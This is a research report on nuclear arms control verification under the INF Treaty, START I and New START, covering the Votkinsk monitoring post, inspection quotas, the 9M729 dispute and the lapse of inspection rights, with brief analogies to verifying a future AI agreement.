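Once CargoScan was working, the Americans had strong evidence that no complete SS-20 was leaving Votkinsk through the portal. They could check every missile, and the fence patrols and exit sensors made it hard to get one out another way. The evidence for the previous 21 months was much weaker, because it came mainly from the few canisters they had opened.

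The inspectors knew much less about what happened inside the plant. Article VIII banned both sides from keeping intermediate-range missiles at production plants from July 1988, but inspectors could not enter the halls to check. The Soviet Union could in principle have assembled SS-20s and stored them there. Such missiles would have been of little military use until they left the plant, when the inspectors would probably have caught them.

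Production elsewhere was a more serious gap. American inspectors were at only one of the three declared Soviet missile plants, so the United States would have had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find a second assembly line. START I's negotiators tried to narrow this gap for mobile intercontinental missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes "suspect-site" inspections, which checked for covert assembly at other plants on an agreed list. Cruise missiles were another gap, because Article XI(6) of the INF Treaty allowed monitoring only at plants that made ballistic missiles.

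The Soviet team at Magna could establish even less. Its checks were good evidence that one former motor plant was not shipping Pershing first stages, but the United States could have made them somewhere else. The checks also had no bearing on Russia's complaint in 2000 about an American target missile called Hera. The United States had built Hera from the two upper stages of the retired Minuteman II, according to the Arms Control Association, and considered it lawful because the treaty allowed certain research boosters. A Russian negotiator, Gennady Khromov, argued in a paper quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *START, INF* (2000) that the exemption did not cover targets for missile defence tests. Inspections at a factory gate could not have settled this disagreement about what the treaty permitted.

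The American post was still worth having because it put inspectors at the gate of the plant best placed to restart SS-20 production. To build more SS-20s, the Soviet Union would have had to use another assembly line and keep it secret.

### Why the Americans stayed after May 2001

INF monitoring ended at both plants at midnight on 31 May 2001. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed on procedures for ending it in December 2000, according to the U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000). Both sides kept monitoring almost to the end, and Interfax reported in early May 2001 that each post still had 30 people.

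The Russians then left Magna, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk because they were also monitoring the plant under START I. That treaty gave each side the right to monitor plants that assembled mobile intercontinental missiles. The United States began using that right at Votkinsk in January 1995, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had absorbed the On-Site Inspection Agency. For more than six years the Americans monitored the plant under both the INF Treaty and START I. A U.S. Department of Defense list of START agreements includes one on how to combine monitoring under the two treaties.

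Under the INF Treaty, the inspectors had to confirm that each missile was not an SS-20, while under START I they counted the mobile missiles that Russia produced. They measured and looked over each canister and recorded a unique identifier from every SS-25 and every SS-27, a newer Russian missile. After May 2001 the Americans still saw every missile that left Votkinsk, but START I did not allow X-ray imaging, so they could no longer use CargoScan, their best tool for ruling out a hidden SS-20.

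Russia had no START I monitoring to keep its team in Utah after INF monitoring ended. Its START I monitoring right applied to a different plant, the Thiokol factory at Promontory, which had assembled the American Peacekeeper missile. Russia never set up a post there. The United States gave notice that Peacekeeper production had stopped, and Russia's right to monitor the plant expired a year later, on 27 April 2001, five weeks before INF monitoring ended at Magna.

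The result was lopsided because of what each country was building. START I allowed monitoring at Votkinsk only while Russia continued to assemble mobile missiles there. Russia kept assembling them, so the American inspectors remained until the treaty expired in December 2009.

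## Inspection rights under START I during and after the reductions

START I capped weapons that both sides kept, whereas the INF Treaty banned the weapons it covered. Either side could build up again after the START I reductions ended, so there was no natural point at which to stop inspections.

Unlike the INF Treaty, the *START I Treaty* had no separate inspection period for the years after the cuts. Article II set ceilings to apply "seven years after entry into force of this Treaty and thereafter", and the inspection rules stayed in force for as long as the treaty did. Inspectors had the same rights and quotas in 2009 as in 1996. Inspections continued for eight years after December 2001 because the treaty had a 15-year term.

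### The types of inspection and their quotas

Article XI lists twelve types of inspection, plus continuous monitoring at missile plants. It gives their purposes, but the quotas are in the treaty's Inspection Protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online as *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. In the table, a reentry vehicle is the part of a missile that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, and each one counted as one warhead under the treaty.

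| Type | Purpose | Yearly quota | Minimum notice | When the right applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | Check the first declared figures | None | 16 hours | Ended 205 days after entry into force |
| Data update | Check later declared figures | 15 | 16 hours | Every year |
| New facility | Check the figures for a newly listed site | None | 16 hours | Within 60 days of each new listing |
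| Suspect-site | Check listed plants for secret assembly of mobile missiles | Counted within the 15 | 16 hours | Every year |
| Reentry vehicle | Check that a missile did not carry too many warheads | 10 | 16 hours | Every year |
| Post-exercise dispersal | Account for mobile missiles after an exercise | Up to 40% of the bases involved, or one if greater | 16 hours | After each exercise |
| Conversion or elimination | Confirm that the owner had converted or destroyed a weapon | None | 72 hours | With each conversion or elimination |
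| Close-out | Confirm that a site had closed | One per site | 72 hours | Within 60 days of each closure notice |
| Formerly declared facility | Confirm that a closed site was still closed | 3 | 16 hours | Every year |
| Technical characteristics exhibition | Measure each type of missile | None | 72 hours | At the start, then for each new type |
| Distinguishability exhibition | Show how types of bomber and cruise missile differ | None | 72 hours | At the start, then for new types |
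| Baseline exhibition | Show that converted, training and retired bombers met the rules | None | 72 hours | At the start, then only after certain cruise missile tests |
| Continuous monitoring | Count the mobile missiles leaving a plant | Up to 30 monitors at each plant | 30 days for the first team | Until a year after notice that production had stopped |

Each side had fixed quotas totalling 28 visits a year: 15 data update or suspect-site inspections, ten reentry vehicle inspections and three visits to closed sites. Either side could use these quotas without a triggering event, and the quotas never fell. Most of the other rights applied again whenever a side opened or closed a site, eliminated a weapon or introduced a new type.

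The treaty also let either side temporarily exempt an air base from data update inspections in "infrequent special cases". According to the official American analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States insisted on this because its heavy bombers also flew conventional missions, as they had in the Gulf War. The United States offered to limit how often and for how long it could use the exemption. The Soviet Union refused to put such limits in writing, arguing that this would amount to approving American operations against other countries in advance.

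Under a much wider exception in Article XIV, either side could suspend all inspections while it dispersed its forces for operational reasons, with no limit on how often or for how long.

### How a site left the list and what inspectors could do afterwards

A site left the list when its owner removed all the treaty's weapons and their support equipment and notified the other side that it had eliminated the facility. The other side then had 60 days to make one close-out inspection, and could not make any other kind of inspection there during that time. Surprise mattered little because the owner had just announced the closure, so the owner had 48 hours after the inspectors arrived in the country to bring them to the site, compared with nine hours from the naming of the site for most short-notice visits.

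After the close-out inspection, or after 60 days if the other side chose not to inspect, the site became a formerly declared facility. Article V(27) banned any activity there connected with strategic offensive arms, the treaty's term for the long-range missiles, launchers and bombers it covered. However, missiles could pass through the site, and bombers could make temporary visits.

The owner could lawfully reopen the site by declaring a new facility at the same place. The other side then had 60 days to inspect it, after which it became an ordinary listed site again. Under the INF Treaty, the owner could not lawfully bring the banned missiles back, even with notice. An inspector who found a missile at a closed START I site would have caught the owner failing to declare it, even if the owner's total was still below the ceiling.

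Each side could inspect formerly declared facilities three times a year, with no more than two of those inspections at the same site. That allowed 24 visits in the eight years after the reductions, compared with 125 in the ten years after elimination under the INF Treaty. The smaller number made sense because START I inspectors could also make 25 other visits a year, mostly to sites still in use.

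At a closed site, inspectors could search everything within the boundary shown on the site diagram for missiles, first stages, certain rocket motors, mobile launchers and support equipment. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* gave them the right to confirm that no undeclared item was present.

As under the INF Treaty, size determined what inspectors could examine. A container or building counted as large enough to hide an item if each of its dimensions was at least 97 per cent of the item's. An American team could bring five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones, according to the US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. For a vehicle, the FAS analysis of the annexes explains that inspectors could measure the enclosed space or its doors, or look inside from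 a place the escort chose.

The protocol's list of sites for these later visits omits air bases and bomber storage sites, although the American analysis describes it as the same as the list for close-out inspections. A closed bomber base could therefore receive one close-out inspection and no further visits. The negotiators may have thought satellites were enough, since a heavy bomber is hard to hide and needs a long runway.

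### Suspect-site inspections and their short reach

Under START I, inspectors could make "suspect-site inspections" only at plants on an agreed list, and only to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile intercontinental missiles or their first stages there. Despite the name, the treaty gave them no right to go wherever something looked wrong. Mobile missiles worried the negotiators most because, once built, they were much harder to find than missiles in silos.

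Under the protocol, a plant was added to the original list if it began to produce missiles at least as large as a mobile intercontinental missile and was not already under continuous monitoring. A plant was also added when continuous monitoring there ended, unless the owner had converted it into another kind of site open to inspection. A missile plant therefore remained open to inspection after it stopped production, with occasional visits replacing the resident inspectors.

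The two sides could agree to take a plant off the list. This provision added nothing legally, but the United States had asked for it to make clear that a plant need not stay on the list forever.

Each suspect-site inspection also used up one of the 15 data update inspections for that year, so a government that wanted to look for secret assembly had to give up a check on a declared base. A side could visit the same plant no more than twice a year.

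If the United States saw something suspicious at an undeclared site, it could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes and technical changes. The commission might then arrange a "special access visit", but only if the host agreed. Under START I, as under the INF Treaty, the parties relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence to monitor undeclared sites.

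### A START I inspection from start to finish

Suppose that in 2004 the United States wanted to carry out a data update inspection at a Russian base for road-mobile SS-25s. It would choose a team of up to ten from a list of up to 400 inspectors it had already given Russia. Russia could object to an inspector only if it had expelled that person, a court had convicted them of a crime, or they were under indictment in Russia.

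As under the INF Treaty, the United States had to give at least 16 hours' notice before its inspectors landed, but did not have to name the site or the type of inspection. The team leader named both between 4 and 24 hours after landing. For baseline and new facility inspections, the leader could wait up to 48 hours.

Within an hour of the time set for naming the site, the Russian side had to stop missiles, launchers and any container large enough to hold a missile from leaving. Some mobile launchers might be away from the base, in a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Greece. The Russian side had 24 hours to return them to their restricted areas, which were fenced parts of the base that each covered up to five square kilometres and held no more than ten launchers. It also had 24 hours, instead of the usual nine, to bring the inspectors to the site.

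At the base, the escorts had up to an hour to brief the team. They stated how many missiles and launchers were present, explained any absences and gave the team a diagram showing where each item was. After the briefing, the team leader chose one restricted area to inspect, along with the base's maintenance facility. The Russian side had five hours to take the team to the restricted area, or eight if it was at least 100 kilometres from the maintenance facility.

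The late choice made a small sample more useful. Russia had to prepare every restricted area for inspection because it did not know which one the team would pick. Launchers in the other areas also had to stay in place for six hours after the briefing, so Russia could not quickly move missiles to make the count appear correct.

The inspectors then counted the missiles and launchers within the same time limits as under the INF Treaty. A measurement within three per cent of the declared figure was acceptable.

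Afterwards, the team leader again had two hours to hand over a factual report listing the treaty items the team had seen and all the measurements.

The team could then go to another site served by the same airport, which teams on short-notice INF inspections could not do. The leader had to announce before the first inspection began that the team planned to continue to another site, but could wait until after that inspection to name it. Teams could therefore make several surprise inspections on one trip without giving the next site more warning than usual.

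The protocol also required the host to tell the inspection team before it set out if fewer than 70 per cent of a base's bombers were going to be there. The team could then pick another site or go home without using up part of its quota.

Reentry vehicle inspections began in much the same way but focused on a single missile. The team leader chose a launcher, and the host had to show that the missile inside carried no more warheads than the treaty assigned to its type. The team could also check one launcher that the host had declared empty. If it contained a missile, the inspectors could examine that missile too, without this counting against their quota.

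### Unique identifiers on mobile missiles

Counting the missiles at a base could not show whether they were the ones the owner had declared, so START I required a unique identifier on every mobile intercontinental missile. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines this as a non-repeating production number that the missile's owner applies with its own technology. The owner had to give the other side all the numbers and include them when it reported changes, such as a missile's move to another base.

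The Americans at Votkinsk recorded the serial number on each new missile as it left the plant. Inspectors later read the serial numbers at the bases and compared them with the declared data. Suppose they found the declared nine missiles at a base, but one had a serial number that Russia had listed at another base. The count would be right, but Russia would still have to explain an unreported move or a possible duplicate.

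Identifiers made it harder to cheat by keeping a hidden force. A secretly built missile would have no valid number, so its owner could not safely bring it to a declared base for repairs or training. Inspectors could expose it by reading the number on that one missile, even if they saw only a small part of the force.

One weakness of the system was that the owner applied the numbers. A cheater could have copied a valid number onto an undeclared missile, and inspectors might have noticed only if they had seen both missiles or found one in the wrong place. Data centre inspectors could track AI chips in the same way if an owner could not easily copy a chip's number or move it to another chip.

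### How many inspections took place

The clearest published count covers the baseline period. According to FAS, inspectors checked 72 facilities in the former Soviet Union and 35 in the United States between March and June 1995. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had postponed this period from days 45 to 165 after entry into force to days 85 to 205.

If the number of sites had stayed the same, 15 data update inspections a year could have covered at most about a fifth of the former Soviet sites and two-fifths of the American ones. Ten reentry vehicle inspections a year covered only ten missiles, or a few more if inspectors found some in launchers that the host had declared empty. The quotas were much too small to verify the whole force, but they deterred violations because the host could not predict which sites or missiles the other side would choose.

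The quotas also put an upper limit on the number of these visits before and after the end of the reductions:

| Visits allowed to each side | Before December 2001 (seven years) | After December 2001 (eight years) |
|---|---|---|
| Data update and suspect-site | 105 | 120 |
| Reentry vehicle | 70 | 80 |
| Formerly declared facility | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 196 | 224 |

These figures are the number of visits allowed, not the number made. The actual numbers may have been lower, particularly for Russia, which appears to have left many of its later INF visits unused. The limit for the first seven years also includes a full quota for 1995, although these inspections could not start until May or June of that year.

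There were also baseline, elimination and close-out inspections. All the baseline inspections took place in 1995, and much of the elimination work was done before December 2001. By then the two countries had decommissioned more than 4,000 strategic warheads since September 1990, according to Bleek's *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions*. The right to watch eliminations continued after that date, because either side might still scrap old missiles and bombers. Inspections therefore changed less after 2001 than they had under the INF Treaty after May 1991.

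### Disputes over compliance

The most public dispute concerned the American Peacekeeper missile, which Moscow called the MX. In January 2001, Russian foreign ministry spokesman Aleksandr Yakovenko accused the United States of violating START I by destroying only the first stage instead of the whole missile, according to a news item in FAS's *START-1 Strategic Arms Reduction Talks*.

The United States could reasonably base its argument on Article III, which counts the first stage as the missile when a missile is stored and transported in stages. But this was a rule for counting missiles, and Russia could answer that it did not apply to destroying them. Inspectors could confirm which stages the United States had destroyed, but they could not decide whether that satisfied the treaty.

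Disagreements of this kind were still unresolved when the reductions ended. The US State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001) announced that the reductions had been completed successfully. A Russian statement from the same month, reproduced by the Acronym Institute (2002), said that Russia still had questions about several American obligations and expected to settle them soon. Neither side treated these questions as a reason to stop inspections.

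In November 2005, four years after the reductions had ended and more than ten years after START I entered into force, the parties were still working out how to inspect one type of missile. That month they made a coordinated statement in the commission about reentry vehicle inspections of the Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Unclassified Attachment to the U.S. Closing Plenary Statement* (2005).

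The commission could deal with such problems without reopening the treaty, because it could change the protocol by agreement as long as the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. By July 2001 it had reached at least 45 numbered agreements, on matters ranging from flight routes to the number of launchers at space launch sites. An inspection system that runs for 15 years needs some way to make such changes, because negotiators cannot foresee every practical problem.

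### New START's eighteen inspections a year

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, partly to replace START I, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains. The new treaty cut the yearly quota from 28 inspections to 18. Ten were Type One inspections of bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two inspections of other sites, including formerly declared ones. An official tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, shows that American inspectors had made 14 visits and Russian inspectors 12 by October of the treaty's second year.

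Inspection capacity fell by less than the number of inspections. In one visit, a Type One team could check a base's declared figures and count the warheads on a missile, which would have taken two inspections under START I. Ten of these combined visits and eight single-purpose ones could therefore do about as much as START I's 28 inspections.

Inspectors also learned more from each warhead count under New START. START I inspectors could confirm only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Under New START, each side had to declare the actual number on each missile, and inspectors checked that figure. In July 2009 the United States reported more than 5,900 warheads under START I's counting rules, although the Pentagon put the number actually deployed at fewer than 2,200.

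New START also extended unique identifiers from mobile missiles to every intercontinental missile, according to the treaty annex published by NTI. More exact declarations and a number on each missile allowed inspectors to learn more from a single visit, which helps explain why the two governments accepted fewer visits.

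## What happened after the inspection rights expired

Inspections ended on schedule under the INF Treaty in 2001 and under START I in 2009. New START inspections stopped in 2020, almost six years before the treaty expired. The things each government could no longer check afterwards are good evidence of how useful the inspections had been.

According to the United States, Russia secretly built a missile banned by the INF Treaty after the treaty's inspections ended. Continuing those inspections under the same rules would probably not have uncovered it. The loss of inspections in 2009 and 2020 was more serious, because those inspections covered weapons that Russia still had.

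### What remained of the INF Treaty after May 2001

On 14 December 2000, the five governments signed the agreement on closing the monitoring posts at a session of the Special Verification Commission. An American official told the Arms Control Association that the governments could still verify compliance by satellite and through other "data collection" methods.

Most of the treaty's other rules had no end date (Reagan Library, 1987). The ban on the missiles, the protection for satellites and the commission all remained in force. Each side still had to send the other a data update every six months and notify it of research booster launches.

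Once the inspection rights expired, neither government could send anyone to look at a site. Either could raise a suspicion in the commission, but it could not make the other side show it anything.

### The 9M729 dispute

The 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8, is a Russian cruise missile that can be fired from a mobile ground launcher. The United States and Russia disagreed about whether it could fly more than 500 kilometres. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, set out the American case in a statement to reporters in late 2018, which his office published as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. The dates below come from that statement and the Congressional Research Service.

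| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Probably by the mid-2000s | Russia starts to develop the missile in secret |
| Late 2000s | Flight tests begin; by 2008 the United States has noticed activity that worries it |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration starts to tell members of Congress |
| 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds Russia in violation |
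| By 2015 | Russia completes the flight tests |
| November 2016 | The Special Verification Commission meets without progress |
| December 2016 | Russia reportedly deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | The commission meets again, and Russia still denies the charge |
| January 2019 | Russia displays the missile's canister |
| August 2019 | The United States withdraws and the treaty ends |

Coats said that Russia had exploited an exception in Article VII(11), which let a side test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, as if it were that kind of missile. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which on its own looked like a test of a permitted short-range weapon. Together, the two sets of tests gave Russia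 a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

Russia denied any violation. According to Coats, it did not admit that the missile existed until the United States had published its Russian name, 9M729. In November 2018 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had fired the missile to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres. That flight proved little, because the treaty defined a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out, and Russia could have loaded less fuel for the test. Russia also refused to answer questions about the earlier flights from the fixed launcher.

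According to Russia Matters, Moscow also complained about American tests of rocket boosters and about armed drones, and Russian analysts objected to the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania. The shipboard version of this launcher can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors. The United States replied that the launchers in Romania could not fire Tomahawks without changes, including to their software. The Russian objection had some force, because outsiders cannot see what software a launcher is running.

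Some analysts thought an agreed display could settle the argument about the 9M729. An article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that the two governments use the commission to work out how Russia could show the missile to American experts. The experts could have estimated its range from the size of the fuel tanks, while Russia covered anything unrelated. In December 2018 Russia said it would not let the United States inspect the missile (Reuters, *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile*, 2018).

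A month later Moscow changed its position. At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the missile if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. On 23 January Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés anyway. It said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than a permitted missile, the 9M728, only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and other NATO officials stayed away, which was reasonable, since nobody can tell from looking at a canister how much fuel the missile inside can carry.

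Russia probably broke the INF Treaty. The United States did not publish the flight data behind its finding, so outsiders cannot check it fully. But Russia never explained the long flights, and a separate technical analysis, *The Moratorium That Was None*, also concluded that the missile's range was well over the limit.

After the treaty ended, Russia said it was voluntarily refraining from deploying missiles of INF range. It dropped that promise on 4 August 2025. If the American account is right, the promise had never meant much, because by then Russia had already been deploying such missiles for more than eight years.

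### Would longer inspections have caught the missile?

The timing alone makes this doubtful. The INF inspection period would have had to last about 20 years rather than 13 to overlap with the first suspicious tests, and more than 28 years to overlap with the reported deployment. Even then, Article XI would have given inspectors little useful access.

Russia's September 2017 test took place at Kapustin Yar, where Lajoie's team had watched the destruction of an SS-20 in 1988. The 1987 data exchange, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, lists Kapustin Yar as a test range for the SS-20 and the older SS-4. Inspectors could therefore visit it at short notice until 2001, and could have continued to do so if the inspection rights had been extended. But they could search only the area inside the agreed site diagram, and Russia could have tested a new missile elsewhere on the range.

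Inspectors who reached the right launch pad would also have struggled to recognise a violation. Testing a cruise missile from a fixed launcher could be lawful, and so could testing a short-range one from a mobile launcher. Inspectors would have had to work out that both tests used the same missile, during short visits that Russia knew about in advance. They had no right to flight data, and they could not have learned the missile's range by measuring the outside of its canister.

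Inspectors could not make ordinary visits to missile plants, and Article XI allowed them to monitor a plant's gates only if it made ballistic missiles. A cruise missile plant would not have qualified even if the monitoring right had never expired.

Events at Votkinsk support this reading of the treaty. The Americans stayed at the plant's gate under START I until December 2009, when Russia was already developing and starting to test the 9M729 cruise missile. Their work did not cover that missile because Russia was building it elsewhere.

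Inspectors could visit launcher factories, including the Barrikady plant in Volgograd, which had made SS-20 launchers and was on the 1987 list. If Russia had built the 9M729's launchers there, inspectors might have seen them, but would still have had to distinguish them from launchers for permitted missiles.

Inspectors would have had their best chance of finding the missile at bases, after it was deployed. According to the Congressional Research Service, one unit with the missile reportedly stayed at Kapustin Yar in December 2016 and another moved to a different base. If either unit had used a site on the 1987 list, a visiting team might have seen a suspicious launcher and reported it. Russia might then have had to admit a year earlier that the missile existed. But Russia could have avoided this by using bases that were not on the list.

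The claim that longer inspections would have caught the missile is therefore weak. US intelligence noticed the suspicious activity by 2008, when the United States had no INF inspectors in Russia. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and tried for about six years to get it to stop, without success. To help with the 9M729, the treaty would have needed different inspection rights, such as access to cruise missile plants or to undeclared sites. An AI agreement could have the same problem if inspectors could visit old data centres for decades but could not enter a new one.

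### The case for lasting access

Supporters of long inspection periods can reply that inspections do more than find banned weapons. A government that expects inspectors has to keep a secret programme away from every listed site, which makes the programme slower and more expensive. Regular inspections also help people on the two sides get to know each other and give them agreed ways to deal with doubts.

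In the CargoScan dispute of 1990, for example, the inspectors could have the disputed canister opened, and experts from both governments soon agreed on a solution at the plant. In the 9M729 dispute, officials met in Geneva and argued about a missile that no American had been allowed to examine. In a 2009 speech quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011), Senator Richard Lugar said that START I's verification had helped to build confidence when doubts arose, and that about 600 inspections had made the United States far safer.

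Two facts count against applying this argument to the 9M729. Russia raised its complaint about the American Hera target missile in 2000, while INF inspectors were still working in both countries, and regular contact did not settle it. Russia also finished testing the 9M729 and deployed it between 2011 and 2020, while American and Russian inspectors were visiting each other's nuclear bases under New START. Those inspections evidently did not deter Russia from violating the INF Treaty.

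The argument is stronger when the doubt is about something inspectors are allowed to examine. In 1990 both sides agreed on what was banned and could check a particular missile, whereas with the 9M729 they disagreed about the facts and had no agreed way to check them.

### Closing the post at Votkinsk in 2009

START I's inspection rights ended with the treaty on 5 December 2009. Russia and the United States did not agree on how to close the Votkinsk post until 20 October, about six and a half weeks earlier. The corresponding INF agreement had come five and a half months before its own deadline. The text of the 2009 agreement, Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement 56, appears in an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009).

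The agreement required the Americans to do three things before the treaty expired. The team leader had to deliver a final monthly report, which the leader and a Russian escort both signed. The team had to stop monitoring and leave Russia. The United States had to remove its property or hand it over.

Most of the text dealt with property. The team leader and the escorts drew up a three-part list of items to be taken home, items to be left with Russia as a gift, and buildings to be returned. The buildings were the headquarters, called the Roosevelt Building, a warehouse, and the Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln buildings, where the monitors lived and worked. The Soviet Union had built all five, and the Americans had first used them under the INF Treaty.

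Russia had to supply cranes, packing materials and trucks if the Americans asked for them. A request for lifting equipment had to arrive ten days before the work, and Russia had to answer at least five days before it. Russian experts could examine everything that was leaving, with the monitors present if they wished. The United States paid for the help it requested. Russia paid the costs of taking over the buildings and whatever else stayed behind, and could not tax any of it.

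Trucks from Votkinsk had to cross Belarus, which was a party to START I but, like Kazakhstan and Ukraine, had not yet consented to the agreement. Russia and the United States therefore agreed to apply it temporarily while they waited for the three countries' consent. The agreement was also due to lapse with the treaty, when some bills would still be unpaid, so the two governments exchanged separate letters on how to settle them afterwards.

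The last Americans left the plant on 4 December, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). Americans had been there for more than 21 years.

### Fourteen months without inspections

Russia did not want monitors at Votkinsk under the next treaty. A source close to the talks told RIA Novosti that Russian inspectors had not monitored a comparable American plant since 2001 and that other measures could serve the same purpose. The complaint about reciprocity was reasonable, but the United States was no longer making new long-range missiles, so Russian inspectors would have had much less to count.

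News reports conflict on whether the United States sought continued monitoring. The Washington Times (2009) reported on 1 December that the Obama administration had decided not to seek it, but RIA Novosti reported on 4 December that Washington was insisting on it. Perhaps American negotiators had pressed for monitoring earlier in the year and then given up.

The Bush administration had already left Votkinsk out of the new treaty it proposed to Moscow in November 2008. Paula DeSutter, who had been its senior verification official, told The Washington Times that the administration had not planned to limit missiles and bombers, so it had no need to count every missile Russia made. The Obama administration did want to limit them, and DeSutter argued that it should have asked to keep the monitors. Congressional officials said the Obama administration had told them it was "stuck" with its predecessor's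 deal, but DeSutter denied there had been any deal.

In the last week of START I, negotiators in Geneva also tried, but failed, to finish a bridging agreement that would have kept some verification going until the new treaty was ready. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised on 4 December to work "in the spirit of START", according to Brookings, but their promise gave neither side any right to inspect. New START entered into force 14 months later, on 5 February 2011, and until then neither country had inspectors at the other's nuclear bases.

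Opinions differed on how much the United States had lost at Votkinsk. A senior Republican Senate aide told The Washington Times that Russia could now deploy hundreds of missiles without the United States knowing, and another said that nobody could count mobile missiles from space. They were more worried because the head of Russia's missile forces had said that Russia would start to assemble and deploy a new missile, the RS-24, once the treaty expired.

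Others thought the loss was manageable. Brookings said the monitors had given the United States a good count of Russia's mobile missiles, but that finding another way to count them was "probably a soluble problem". Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I, said the monitoring dated from when Washington feared large stocks of spare missiles and launchers, and that this fear had "proven not to be a genuine worry". New START replaced the monitors with at least 48 hours' notice before any new solid-fuelled missile left a Russian plant, identifiers on every missile, and yearly inspections.

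The second view has held up better. In March 2014, Russia declared 498 deployed missiles and bombers under New START, well below the limit of 700, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Russia had not used the gap to add hundreds of missiles to its declared force. That figure would not have included a secret stock of spares, though, and watching the factory gate had been the best way to rule one out.

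Losing all inspections was more serious than losing the post at Votkinsk. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, warned that without a new treaty the United States would have no right to inspect Russia's forces. He and other officials used the gap in inspections to argue for ratifying New START, whereas their successors in 2026 had no new treaty to offer.

### New START's inspections stop early

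The United States and Russia halted New START's inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2021 they still extended the treaty by five years, to 5 February 2026.

When the United States tried to restart inspections in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that American travel restrictions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine would prevent its inspectors from making their own visits. The two sides arranged to meet in Cairo in late November to discuss the problem, but Russia called the meeting off the day before. In January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was not complying with the treaty.

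President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. His government said it would still respect the limits on warheads, missiles and bombers and give notice of missile tests. The United States called the suspension unlawful. By June, in response, it had withheld its own data updates, notices about the location of its forces and missile test data, and had formally suspended Russian inspections. Each side then had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was keeping to the limits.

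Intelligence is a poor substitute for some of these checks. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads are inside each missile. New START's inspections, which stopped in March 2020, could detect extra warheads. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calculated that if Russia put too many warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random inspections would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one of those missiles. If it did so on a fifth, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

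Schneider (2026), of the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, argues that Russia may have used those years to add warheads and could have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western estimates. This is speculation and does not show that Russia added any, but regular inspections would have given the United States a way to test the idea.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). Washington did not accept and said it wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. That period ended in August without a new agreement.

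Both governments say they are interested in talks, but none have begun. In July Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused the United States of preparing to put reserve warheads back on its missiles and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

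On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no arms control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused to join talks on cutting nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). At the start of December 2026, no treaty limited American or Russian nuclear forces, and neither country had the right to inspect the other's.

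## Whether inspection rights can outlast withdrawal from a treaty

The INF Treaty and START I offer no example of inspections after withdrawal, so the evidence has to come from other agreements. International law lets governments agree to such inspections in advance, and a few nuclear agreements provide for something similar. But North Korea and Iran have both shut inspectors out while still legally bound to admit them. An AI agreement would therefore be safer if the most important checks took place before a state left.

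### What Article 70 permits

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties begin, operate and end, sets the default rule. The end of a treaty "releases the parties from any obligation further to perform the treaty" (FCDO, 1980). The same applies to a state that withdraws from a treaty with many parties, from the day its withdrawal takes effect, so an ordinary inspection right ends on that day.

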